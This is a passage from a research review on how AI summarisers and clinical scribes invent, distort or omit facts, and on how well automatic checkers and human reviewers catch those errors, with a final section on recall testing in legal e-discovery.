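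## How often do models invent or distort what the record says?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, between about 6% and almost half of model outputs contained unsupported statements. The range is wide because the tests differed in source type, output length and grading strictness. When working from long written records, models probably omit information more often than they invent it.

### Five ways to get one line wrong

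Suppose a warehouse worker, Ms Okafor, testifies: "I think the guard told me the gate was unlocked." A model could turn that line into any of these timeline entries:

| Entry | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The guard reported the unlocked gate to the police. | Fabrication, since nobody mentioned the police |
| The guard told Okafor that the gate was unlocked. | Hedge removed |
| The gate was unlocked. | Second-hand account stated as fact |
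| Okafor told the guard that the gate was unlocked. | Statement given to the wrong person |
| The guard left the gate unlocked (citing this line). | Real citation that does not support the entry |

A lawyer who searches the transcript for "police" will find no matches and realize that the entry was fabricated. The other four entries distort the testimony but reuse the witness's own words, so a quick search will seem to confirm them.

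A model can also mislead by quoting a legal rule correctly but leaving out the part that applies. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, imagine someone who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An answer could correctly quote a court rule that sets a 30-day limit, but the next part of that rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Checking only that the rule exists would not catch this error.

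### Invented examinations in clinical notes

Some of the best recent evidence comes from medicine, where AI scribes draft doctors' notes from consultations. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. The consultations were UK sessions between real clinicians and actors, US clinic visits, and 40 scenarios the researchers wrote.

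Claude Opus 5 went through each note twelve times, looking for one particular type of error in each of eleven passes and for anything else in the other. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then checked each of these against the full transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so, and a third model settled disagreements. The remaining 618 came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the notes.

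Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, but the note still described the rash under a physical-examination heading. Fox and colleagues confirmed this kind of error in ten consultations. They give no rate because they don't know how many of the other consultations took place by phone.

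The scribes also filled gaps with invented details. When one patient's name was inaudible, the note called them "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. The note for a patient who gave his name as John Smith described a 32-year-old woman. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible and the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Case files have similar gaps, such as illegible signatures and redacted names.

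Other errors were distortions. A heart test that reception still had to book was recorded as performed that day, and a choice between two antibiotics was recorded as two prescriptions. In another consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint, then immediately switched to a wrist brace, but two products recorded the splint as fitted. A witness in a deposition may take much longer to correct an answer, which gives a model more chance to miss the correction.

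A scribe in a real clinic would often have the patient's name, sex and appointment date on file. Excluding errors about identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a confirmed failure to 24.8%.

The figure depends even more on how strict the checker is. Fox and colleagues rechecked the candidate errors from 115 of the notes with the same model, but told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. It confirmed 79.0% of the candidates, up from 9.3%, and the share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. GPT-5.5, working alone under the strict instruction, flagged 54.8% of the notes. The 31.3% figure is therefore best read as the share of notes with an error that remained after a determined attempt to explain it away.

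Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the models had confirmed. They upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors and all 13 of the rejected ones. Either the standard for confirming errors was too strict, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone has flagged.

### How far this carries over to case files

Consultations are useful for this purpose because the transcript contains everything the two people said, so a checker can read all of it and determine whether it supports a statement. In a 5,000-page case file, the checker would have to search the whole file before calling an entry unsupported.

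Summarising one conversation is also easier than summarising a lawsuit, which has competing accounts, near-duplicate documents and many more people to confuse with each other. In other ways the scribes' task was harder. Two of them worked from audio, so some of their errors may be mishearings, such as Cetraben (a skin cream) becoming cetirizine (an antihistamine). A certified deposition transcript avoids most errors of that kind. Clinical notes also have standard headings, and a heading for examination findings may lead a model to invent some. The date column of a timeline may likewise lead a model to supply an exact day that the record doesn't give.

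Doctors make these mistakes too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to the census, reports an audit of 98 clinician-written notes from public research collections, all of which differed materially from their transcripts. Missing facts were the most common problem, but some notes also removed hedges. One turned "i think you've got a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis. Fox and colleagues did not run human notes through their own checks, but they cite a scribe vendor's comparison that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes from the same visits.

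### Believing the narrator and dropping the caveat

A model can also accept a party's account of what happened as fact. In *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?*, Hoeben-Kuil, van Dijck and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarize the legally relevant facts in each of 120 YouTube videos of damp flats, car crashes, storm damage and exploding batteries, in two or three sentences and using only what the video showed. Of the summaries, 55% had no invented or incorrect details, and 64.2% covered every relevant event.

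Some errors were distortions. The model called insects cockroaches when the footage did not show what kind they were. It sometimes repeated a narrator's claim that the pictures did not support, which matters in a dispute because the person filming is often one of the parties. The model did worst on traffic videos, probably because the software sampled only one frame per second and the model invented what happened in between. The researchers did the rating themselves and often disagreed, especially about completeness, so the percentages are rough. The model dates from mid-2025.

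Summaries of research papers also lose qualifiers. According to *The summary that ate the caveat*, an online training page, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found that AI summaries were about five times as likely as expert-written ones to drop qualifiers that limit a finding. Newer models did this more than older ones, and asking for accuracy roughly doubled the problem. The page treats this as omission because the caveat disappears. In a timeline it would be a distortion, because the remaining claim is broader than the source's. For example, "Both deliveries I checked were late" could become "the deliveries were late".

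The page suggests having the model first quote every condition and exception, then mark which ones it left out of the summary. It gives no test results for this method.

Telling a model to stay within its source doesn't guarantee that it will. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise clinical trial records and forbade them to add anything. One person scored a sample of the summaries on six qualities, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Avoiding unsupported claims scored lowest, with an average of 1.55. The sample held only 51 items, so the ranking is more useful than the average score.

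### What the leaderboards measure

Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools to businesses, runs a well-known leaderboard that measures how often models invent things in summaries. Models summarise articles that Vectara keeps private, and software checks whether each summary contains anything that the article does not. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), a blog post, reports that in March 2026 this happened in 10.4% of summaries by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

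These rates can't be compared with those from other tests. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists 6.26% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.85% for GPT-4o, but those rates come from a separate leaderboard with its own grader. Vectara designed its current test to be hard even for leading models, so Gemini's higher rate there does not mean Gemini got worse.

The grounding test in Google's FACTS benchmark checks whether long answers stay within the documents supplied. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on this test, give or take 2.1 points. Google and Anthropic have since released newer models. The score also depends on automatic graders, and most of the hallucination detectors tested on *FaithBench*, a set of deliberately difficult summaries, were right only about half the time.

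Error rates will be much higher if one bad sentence makes a whole summary count as wrong than if each sentence is counted separately. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Asgari and colleagues in which 50 doctors read 12,999 sentences from model-written clinical notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. If each sentence independently had that chance of being wrong, 14% of ten-sentence summaries and 59% of timelines with 60 entries would contain an error.

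### Errors near the end of a long summary

Invention may not be spread evenly through an output. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, at up to 30% of the original length. They split each summary into small facts, and another model scored from 0 to 1 how well the source supported each fact. They then averaged the scores for each fifth of the summary. The table gives three results for Wikipedia articles of about 7,000 tokens:

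| Model and method | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, whole article | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, article in pieces, then merged | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B, whole article | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Across article lengths, the last fifth of Llama's summaries scored between 3.3 and 11.8 points below the average of the rest. Scores for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also fell towards the end, more steeply in long summaries than in short ones. Mistral's scores mostly did not fall.

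Yang and colleagues suggest that as a summary grows, the model relies more on what it has already written and less on the source. They measured attention, the weight a model gives each piece of earlier text when choosing the next word. In Llama, attention to the generated text was nearly four times as strong for the final sentence as for the first or middle one. In Mistral, it was about equal for all three. This fits the explanation, but comparing two models can't establish a cause.

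The method compares each fact with one passage at a time, so a true statement that draws on several passages can score badly, and the scores can't be read as error rates. Writers often put such statements at the end, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and recovered by the end.

All four models were small and are now old, so the effect may be weaker or absent in current ones. The effect would be a problem for a timeline because the last entries are the latest events, often the dismissal, the ruling or the settlement. A lawyer with little time could check those first. Summarising the source in pieces removed most of the drop for Llama, but this approach makes it easier to miss facts that matter only in combination.

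### The Home Office's asylum summaries

Between May and October 2024, the UK Home Office piloted a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. The transcripts can exceed 50 pages. Technical specialists read every summary before any official used it and removed 9% as inaccurate or missing information, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The evaluation does not give separate figures for the two faults or describe how strict the specialists were.

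Of the officials who used the remaining summaries, 23% (probably six of the 26 who gave usable survey responses) were not fully confident in them. The summaries had no references to the transcript, which kept the pilot simple. Officials who used the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, but some said they saved little time because the references were missing.

The Home Office also compared samples of decisions made with and without the tool, and found similar quality. That comparison can't show how a faulty summary affects a decision, because the specialists had already removed the summaries they judged faulty.

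In a 2026 answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page, a minister said that the tool was still not in operational use. A legal opinion reported by EIN, a UK immigration law service, objects that such tools "create new text" for the official instead of only organising what the applicant said. The same objection applies to a timeline if the model writes the entries in its own words.

### The Mississippi order

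On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate, a US federal judge, temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. Two days later, the state's lawyers asked him to correct the order. Corder (2025) reports in *Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi’s anti-DEI law* that the order named the wrong parties, described allegations that were not in the complaint and put quotation marks around words that were not in the statute. It also relied on four people's sworn statements that were not in the record.

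Wingate replaced the order on 23 July and later called the mistakes "clerical". Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected to that word and asked how the chambers had used AI. In a letter dated 21 October, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to "synthesize publicly available information on the docket" as a starting point for the draft. The court then published an early draft without the usual checks. Wingate blamed this lapse in human oversight and did not specify which errors came from the software.

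Gathering information from a docket is close to routine retrieval, which the AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts places in its lowest risk tier. Here, though, the information went directly into a court order in a live case.

The replacement order still cited a 1974 case that does not seem to exist, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025). Wingate has since required a second clerk to review every draft, and staff now attach a printed copy of every cited case, which should catch invented ones. Wingate mentions no similar rule for sworn statements and other evidence in the letter, so the second clerk would have to notice that four witnesses were missing from the file.

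Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a decision the same week that Wingate replaced his. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* notes that the decision attributed quotations to rulings that did not contain them and described motions as denied when courts had granted them. The press release cites an unnamed source who said that a temporary assistant had used AI for the draft. In both cases, the lawyers involved found the errors because they could read the published ruling.

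### Is fabrication now rarer than omission?

For long written sources, it probably is. The evidence is less clear when the source is short or is not text:

| Test | Added or wrong | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Canadian judgments (small 2024 models) | 2% to 6% of important facts | 28% to 56% of important facts |
| Clinical notes, sentence by sentence | 1.47% of sentences in the notes | 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts |
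| Clinical notes, two earlier audits | 10% to 21% of errors | 54% to 86% of errors |
| Clinical notes, 2026 census | 63% of errors | 23% of errors |
| Legal summaries of videos | 45% of summaries | 36% of summaries |

The first row comes from Elaraby and Litman's test, and the second from Asgari and colleagues. The two earlier audits, by Biro and colleagues and by Kernberg and colleagues, used human reviewers. Fox and colleagues cite both audits.

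Much of the apparent contradiction between the census and the earlier audits comes from how the census's checkers worked. Only one of the eleven targeted searches looked for omissions. The checking models confirmed 24.6% of the suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions, because it is easier to show that a fact is absent from a transcript than that it belonged in the note. They also rejected some omissions because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. If they had confirmed omissions at the same rate as fabrications, the search for omissions would have produced about 316 confirmed errors instead of 78, more than any other category. Fox and colleagues also counted an error twice if two searches found it.

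The video result is harder to dismiss. It may arise because a short clip has few facts to leave out, while a model that sees one frame per second has many gaps to fill. Williams's trial summaries fit this explanation, because each had to reach 150 words from a record of only seven fields. If so, omissions should become more common relative to inventions as the record grows and the summary stays the same length.

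It is also unclear whether models distort facts more often than they invent them. In the census, 33.5% of errors were facts recorded wrongly and 29.3% were added content. In the audit by Kernberg and colleagues, which tested ChatGPT-4, additions outnumbered wrong facts by about three to one.

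## Do automatic checkers and human reviewers notice what is missing?

Automatic checkers mostly miss omissions, because the usual kind tests only the statements an output contains. Language models asked to look for gaps did little better than chance in a large 2026 test. Listing the facts in the source and then looking for each one in the output works better, but the best version of that method still missed more than 60% of the faulty documents. Human reviewers seem to catch omissions about as often as other errors, which was a quarter to a third of the time in one experiment with doctors.

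### How an automatic faithfulness score works

Most faithfulness scores work much like the one in Yang and colleagues' test. Software splits the output into single claims, and a model rates how well the source supports each one. When the source is long, the model usually rates each claim against only the passages closest to it in meaning, and the highest rating counts. The score is the average over all claims.

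The software checks only claims that appear in the output, so an event that the timeline leaves out has no effect on the score. Suppose a timeline has three entries, which score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, for an average of 0.7. Deleting the last entry raises the average to 0.85, even if that entry was a clumsy description of the most important event in the case. A timeline that contained only the filing date would score close to 1. The score therefore estimates precision, not recall.

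Keeping the best rating is a particular problem with evidence. If a witness says on page 40 that she signed in May and on page 210 corrects this to June, page 40 still supports an entry that says May, so the entry scores well. Averaging also hides errors, since one invented entry among 60 lowers the score by less than two points out of 100.

### How steady the scores are on long documents

The scores are also unreliable measures of faithfulness when the source is long. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite summaries of science fiction stories, computer science papers and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. It rewrote each summary in seven ways that should not affect faithfulness, so a reliable score should barely change. The rewrites included paraphrases, simpler sentences, shorter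 versions and equivalent negatives, such as "did not accept" for "rejected".

On the judgments, AlignScore's scores dropped sharply for paraphrases, equivalent negatives and shorter versions, and BARTScore's fell after nearly every kind of edit. MiniCheck's scores changed least, but they also fell for equivalent negatives, which are common in legal writing.

The software's settings affected the scores as much as the wording did. When the software compared each summary sentence with single sentences from the judgment, AlignScore's average was 0.36. Including the two sentences on either side raised the average for the same summaries to 0.64. A vendor could therefore report either number for the same product. Scores on the judgments also fell for general claims that resembled many parts of the text. A timeline entry such as "the parties negotiated throughout the spring" is that kind of claim.

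No human graded these summaries, so the test shows that the scores are unsteady but not which rating was right. GPT-4o may also have changed the meaning in some rewrites. Shortening a summary removes details, yet Mujahid and colleagues count a score as reliable if it stays the same after shortening. By that standard, a perfectly reliable faithfulness score would be unaffected by omissions.

An LLM judge can read the whole source instead of a few passages. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, compared a judge built on GPT-4o with human verdicts on eight sets of summaries. The judge's accuracy was 64.1%, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. They then changed the order of the source documents, which doesn't affect whether a summary is faithful. Accuracy moved from 52.2% to 60.0% on one set of news stories, and by 2.4 to 6.0 points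 on the four other sets they reordered.

The paper recommends comparing the summary with each document separately and keeping the best rating. This was nearly as accurate, at 63.3%, and the order of the documents doesn't affect the result. GPT-4o is an old model and a current one would probably do better, but if the checker reads all the documents together, a lawyer who sorts the same emails by sender instead of by date could still get a different score.

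### Asking a model what is missing

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* uses 500 pairs of clinical notes to test whether LLM judges catch omissions when told to look for them as well as other errors. The notes in each pair are identical except for one error that the researchers introduced. They removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered one in the other 202. Fox, the lead author, works for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and one of the judges tested came from Composo's own product. The researchers released the pairs, prompts and results, so outsiders can rerun the test.

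The main measure is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the LLM judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean twin, with ties counting as half. If it scores the flawed note lower in 20 pairs out of 100, the same in 70 and higher in 10, the result is 0.55, while random guessing would give 0.50 on average. This measure overstates how well the judge would do in real use, where there is no clean twin to compare with. The last two columns below show the results when the judge sees one note at a time. Eight designs cover every combination of three choices: what to check, how to answer, and whether to ask once or eight times and combine the answers.

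| Told to check | Answer | Times asked | Pairs: added or altered fact | Pairs: missing fact | Notes with a missing fact flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | 0 to 10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
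| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | 0 to 10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

All eight designs were good at spotting added or altered facts, but none was useful for spotting missing ones. The two that flagged about 40% of the notes with a missing fact also flagged almost a third of the complete notes, so a flag was only weak evidence that a fact was missing.

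Rewording the prompt helped a little. The prompt for Composo's own judge included the instruction "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting it lowered the share of flawed notes flagged from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an explicit instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised the share to 25.6%. The judge flagged 12.1% of clean notes under each of the three wordings.

These tests used a GPT model that answered without reasoning first, because companies often run checkers that way to save money. Letting it reason at length raised one design's score on missing facts from 0.570 to 0.670, but its score on added and altered facts also rose, so the gap remained. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better overall. When asked once for a score on both support and completeness, it reached 0.683 on missing facts and 0.961 on added and altered ones, and it flagged 19.9% of notes with a missing fact and 2.1% of clean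 notes. The paper also cites Chen and colleagues, who gave models lists with planted faults and found that they caught inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones.

### Why a gap is hard to find

The same weakness appears in a much simpler task. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, and the average input was only 5,000 tokens. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an F1 score of 71.2%. On the code changes, no model scored above 40.0%.

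Fu and colleagues tested three models on finding lines from Harry Potter inserted into the poems and the code. The models found nearly all of the inserted lines in the poems and scored at least 86.2% on the code. They scored 56.9% lower on average at finding removed lines.

Fu and colleagues suggest that models find removed lines harder to detect than inserted ones because a removed line leaves no text to attend to. When they tested this by putting a "missing line" marker wherever they had removed a line, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The marker also can't fix summaries, because placing it correctly requires already knowing what is missing.

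The models tested are from early 2025, and newer ones are very likely better at this. Ordinary file-comparison software solves the task perfectly, since the two texts match line by line. A summary doesn't match its source that way, so spotting an omission means recognising that no sentence, in any wording, conveys a particular fact. The models did worse when fewer lines were missing. If that carries over to summaries, it may be harder to notice that a timeline lacks one crucial email than that it lacks half the evidence.

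### Listing the facts first

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* proposes replacing the open question "is anything missing?" with a separate question about each fact. One model lists the facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note. Another removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. A model then looks for each remaining fact in the note, and the software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

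The researchers also tried a cheaper version, in which a single prompt tells one model to list the facts and check them in the same answer. The prompt came from a program that repeatedly rewrites prompts and keeps the ones that score best. The program arrived at the same procedure, which is some evidence that the procedure itself is what helps. The prompt worked only when the model had room to reason.

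| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with a missing fact that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes missing a critical fact that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Notes where the removed fact survived elsewhere in the note | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| Clean notes that it flagged by mistake | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What the user receives | The missing fact, with its grade | A score below 10 |
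| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

If 15 of 100 notes lacked an important fact, roughly the share in the same team's earlier census of commercial notes, then at these rates the single prompt would flag five or six of the 15 and about five of the 85 good notes. About half of its flags would be wrong, and nine or ten flawed notes would pass.

The rates also changed when the researchers tested real notes from the census instead of planted omissions. At the same settings, the single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 44.2% of those the census had found faultless. The version with separate steps flagged 51.7% and 22.4%. Real notes leave out more than one fact each, and some of the supposedly faultless ones probably had omissions too. After the researchers reset its threshold on these notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% with 5.2% false alarms. Buyers therefore have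 to calibrate such a checker on their own documents.

Having a list of facts accounts for only about a third of the improvement. An ordinary LLM judge that had the list but still gave one overall score reached 0.634 on missing facts. Giving a separate verdict on each fact raised this to 0.786. An overall score hides a missing fact because one omission among 38 lowers the average by less than three points, so a timeline that a vendor describes as 97% complete could still lack the dismissal.

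Neither version could handle a fact that appears in a note but not in the section where it belongs. For example, an allergy might be missing from the allergy section but appear in the doctor's reasoning about a prescription. The equivalent in a chronology is a payment that has no entry of its own but is mentioned in the description of a later meeting. The version with separate steps was also poor at spotting added and altered facts (0.661), so it would have to run alongside an ordinary faithfulness check.

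The human validation is limited. A doctor who co-wrote the paper reviewed ten notes on which the separate-step method and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The doctor agreed with the separate-step method every time, without knowing which judgment came from which method.

For a case file, the harder problem is making the list of facts to check against. On single consultations, the listing model recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had written down beforehand. As earlier sections described, models omit more facts from such lists as texts get longer. A list drawn from a 5,000-page record would rely on the same kind of extraction as the timeline, so both could omit the same email, and the check would not detect the gap. Using a different model for the list and running it one document at a time should make that less likely.

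*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary includes a fact by changing only that fact in the source, for instance from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measuring how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to the existing summary. If the summary includes the fact, its probability should fall. With four small open models and 80 pairs of meeting summaries, the method had a 76% to 83% chance of ranking a summary that lacked the fact as more likely to be missing it than one that included it. The best method that compared only the texts had a 64% chance. But rewording the source without changing its meaning also shifted the probabilities, and correcting for this lowered the range to 59% to 62%. The user also has to specify which fact to test, so this method needs a list as well.

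### Deciding what ought to be there

No summary contains everything, so someone has to grade the importance of each fact on the list. Models disagree about these grades unless they have written rules. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two successive models from one company gave the same importance grade to 66% of 171 details. Random grading in the same proportions would have produced about 59% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.18. Most of the disagreements were in one direction. Of the 52 details that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

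The researchers then wrote a rubric under which a detail is critical if the next doctor to read the note would plausibly act differently because of the error, or if the error removes a safeguard such as an allergy warning. With the rubric, two models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 details. This overstates the rubric's effect, because the models and the details changed too. On the original kind of comparison, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56. A clinician with no other role in the study applied the rubric to 12 findings, matching the study's grade on nine and differing by one grade on three.

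A legal rubric could test whether a competent lawyer would plead, settle or question a witness differently without a given fact. The result depends on the issues in dispute, so someone would have to rewrite part of the rubric for each case and whenever the issues changed.

Comparing the output with a document that a person wrote avoids the grading, but that document has its writer's omissions, as the Clearinghouse's summaries do. The earlier audit of 98 clinician-written notes found an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per note in the British collection and 7.1 in the American one. These counts are probably too high, because a model did the auditing to a strict standard and the British notes were brief by design.

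In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh (2026) trained a model on hospital summaries written before language models were widely used, so that it learned which sentences in a patient's notes clinicians tend to include. It then lists the highly ranked sentences that an AI summary doesn't cover. Across 25 hospital admissions, the method found an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians confirmed, against 3.3 for a set of prompted language models.

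A law firm with years of chronologies and their source files could try the same method. However, the method learns what people usually include, so it would probably give a low rank to a friendly lunch between a manager and a job applicant, even in a case about favouritism.

### What human reviewers catch

The best evidence on human reviewers comes from doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained planted errors. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated vaccine advice, one missed the signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child as a stomach bug. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor caught all four. Between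 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited.

According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the doctors caught omissions at about the same rate as objective errors, so people may not share the models' particular weakness in noticing what is missing. The comparison is rough because there were only four planted errors. It may also overstate how well someone reading a timeline would notice omissions. A doctor can tell from training alone that a reply about a possible clot lacks an urgent warning, but a lawyer can't know from training that an email exists.

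Having the source document seems to help reviewers notice omissions. The same paper cites a study in which clinicians who had the source found 50.4% of omissions. In another study it cites, 12 radiologists found an average of 61.8% of the words missing from reports, though one found 42% and another 92%. The radiologists had the easier task, because a missing word usually leaves a visibly broken sentence.

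Of the 20 doctors in the Biro experiment, 19 called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, better models could make reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain, because a lawyer who has opened 30 citations in a row and found them all correct has little reason to open the next.

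Software can make the reviewer's task more specific. The prototype by Farzi and colleagues shows a deposition summary beside a model-generated list of key facts, each with its page and line numbers. It marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing from the summary, and clicking a citation opens the testimony. It also checks whether each citation in the summary is accurate and sufficient. It can compare two summaries to show which facts appear in only one, but the lawyer makes all the edits.

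Like the clinical method, this turns the search for omissions into a list to work through. It also has the same weakness, because a lawyer who sees no missing facts on screen may stop looking. Farzi and colleagues describe the design but do not test it on lawyers. One of them works for Nextpoint, the legal software company whose gift supported the work. They cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting the source text made legal experts trust a summary more and edit it faster, but neither result shows that the experts caught more errors.

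### The time that checking takes

Even for short texts, it is unclear whether AI drafts save time once people have checked them. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a New York University study in which doctors saved about 20 seconds per reply, a gain that reviewing and editing might cancel out. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes Tai-Seale and colleagues' study of 10,679 replies, in which doctors who had AI drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer messages.

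Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in AI-drafted replies to patients add to doctors' editing. C4TBH's *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*, a summary of the same research on 146,000 messages, adds that fixing a draft can take longer than writing the reply from scratch.

Clinicians' impressions are more favourable than the measurements. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts and that the measured savings were inconsistent, but many still felt that their work had become lighter. A law firm that surveys its staff about a timeline tool could likewise get favourable answers whether or not the tool saves time.

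A doctor can check all of a reply to a patient because it is only a few paragraphs long. With a timeline of a long record, though, the time saved depends mostly on how much of the record the reader decides not to open. The 23 minutes that Home Office officials saved on each asylum transcript apparently don't include the time specialists spent vetting the summaries beforehand.

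## How do lawyers test whether a document search has missed anything?

Lawyers read a random sample of the documents that the search excluded and use the number of responsive documents in it to estimate how many the search missed. A document is responsive if a party must hand it over because it falls within the other side's request. The test doesn't require a list of what the search should have found. The estimate is imprecise when responsive documents are rare, as they usually are, and lawyers often apply the test to only one stage of the search.

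### The search

*Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2018) defines e-discovery as the process of identifying, preserving, searching, reviewing and handing over electronic documents. In a US civil case, each side sends the other written requests, and each searches its own files for documents that match. The searching party may be reluctant to find the most damaging documents, and the other side can't see what it leaves out.

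Lawyers are poor judges of how complete their own searches are. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, recount a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals wrote keyword searches for 51 requests. They stopped working on each request when they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found about 20%. About 80% of what they retrieved was relevant, which probably explains their confidence. Blair and Maron found the missed documents by writing much broader searches and sampling the results.

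Technology-assisted review (TAR) uses software that learns from reviewers' decisions. In the older form, TAR 1, lawyers label a training set, and the software learns which language is associated with responsive documents. The lawyers then compare its predictions with their own labels on a separate random set, the control set, and add training documents until the two agree well enough. The software scores the whole collection once, and reviewers read only the documents above a cut-off. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026), the first generative AI products for document review work the same way, but with a written prompt in place of the training set. Three of the five co-authors work for Relativity, which sells such a product.

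Continuous active learning, or TAR 2, has no separate training stage. The version that Cormack and Grossman published in 2015 works like this:

1. The reviewer finds one relevant document, or writes an artificial one from the wording of the request.
2. The software adds 100 random documents and temporarily treats them as irrelevant. This is nearly always right, because most of the collection is irrelevant.
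3. It learns to tell the two groups apart and picks out the highest-scoring document.
4. The reviewer reads that document and labels it.
5. The software adds the label to its training data, replaces the 100 random documents with new ones, and repeats the process with a slightly larger batch each time.

Reviewers usually stop when new batches contain few responsive documents. On four test requests, an earlier version of the method reached 75% recall after people had read between 6,000 and 11,000 documents. That was less than 2% of the collection, which held 569,034 emails (Cormack and Grossman, 2026, *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*).

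### Sampling what the search set aside

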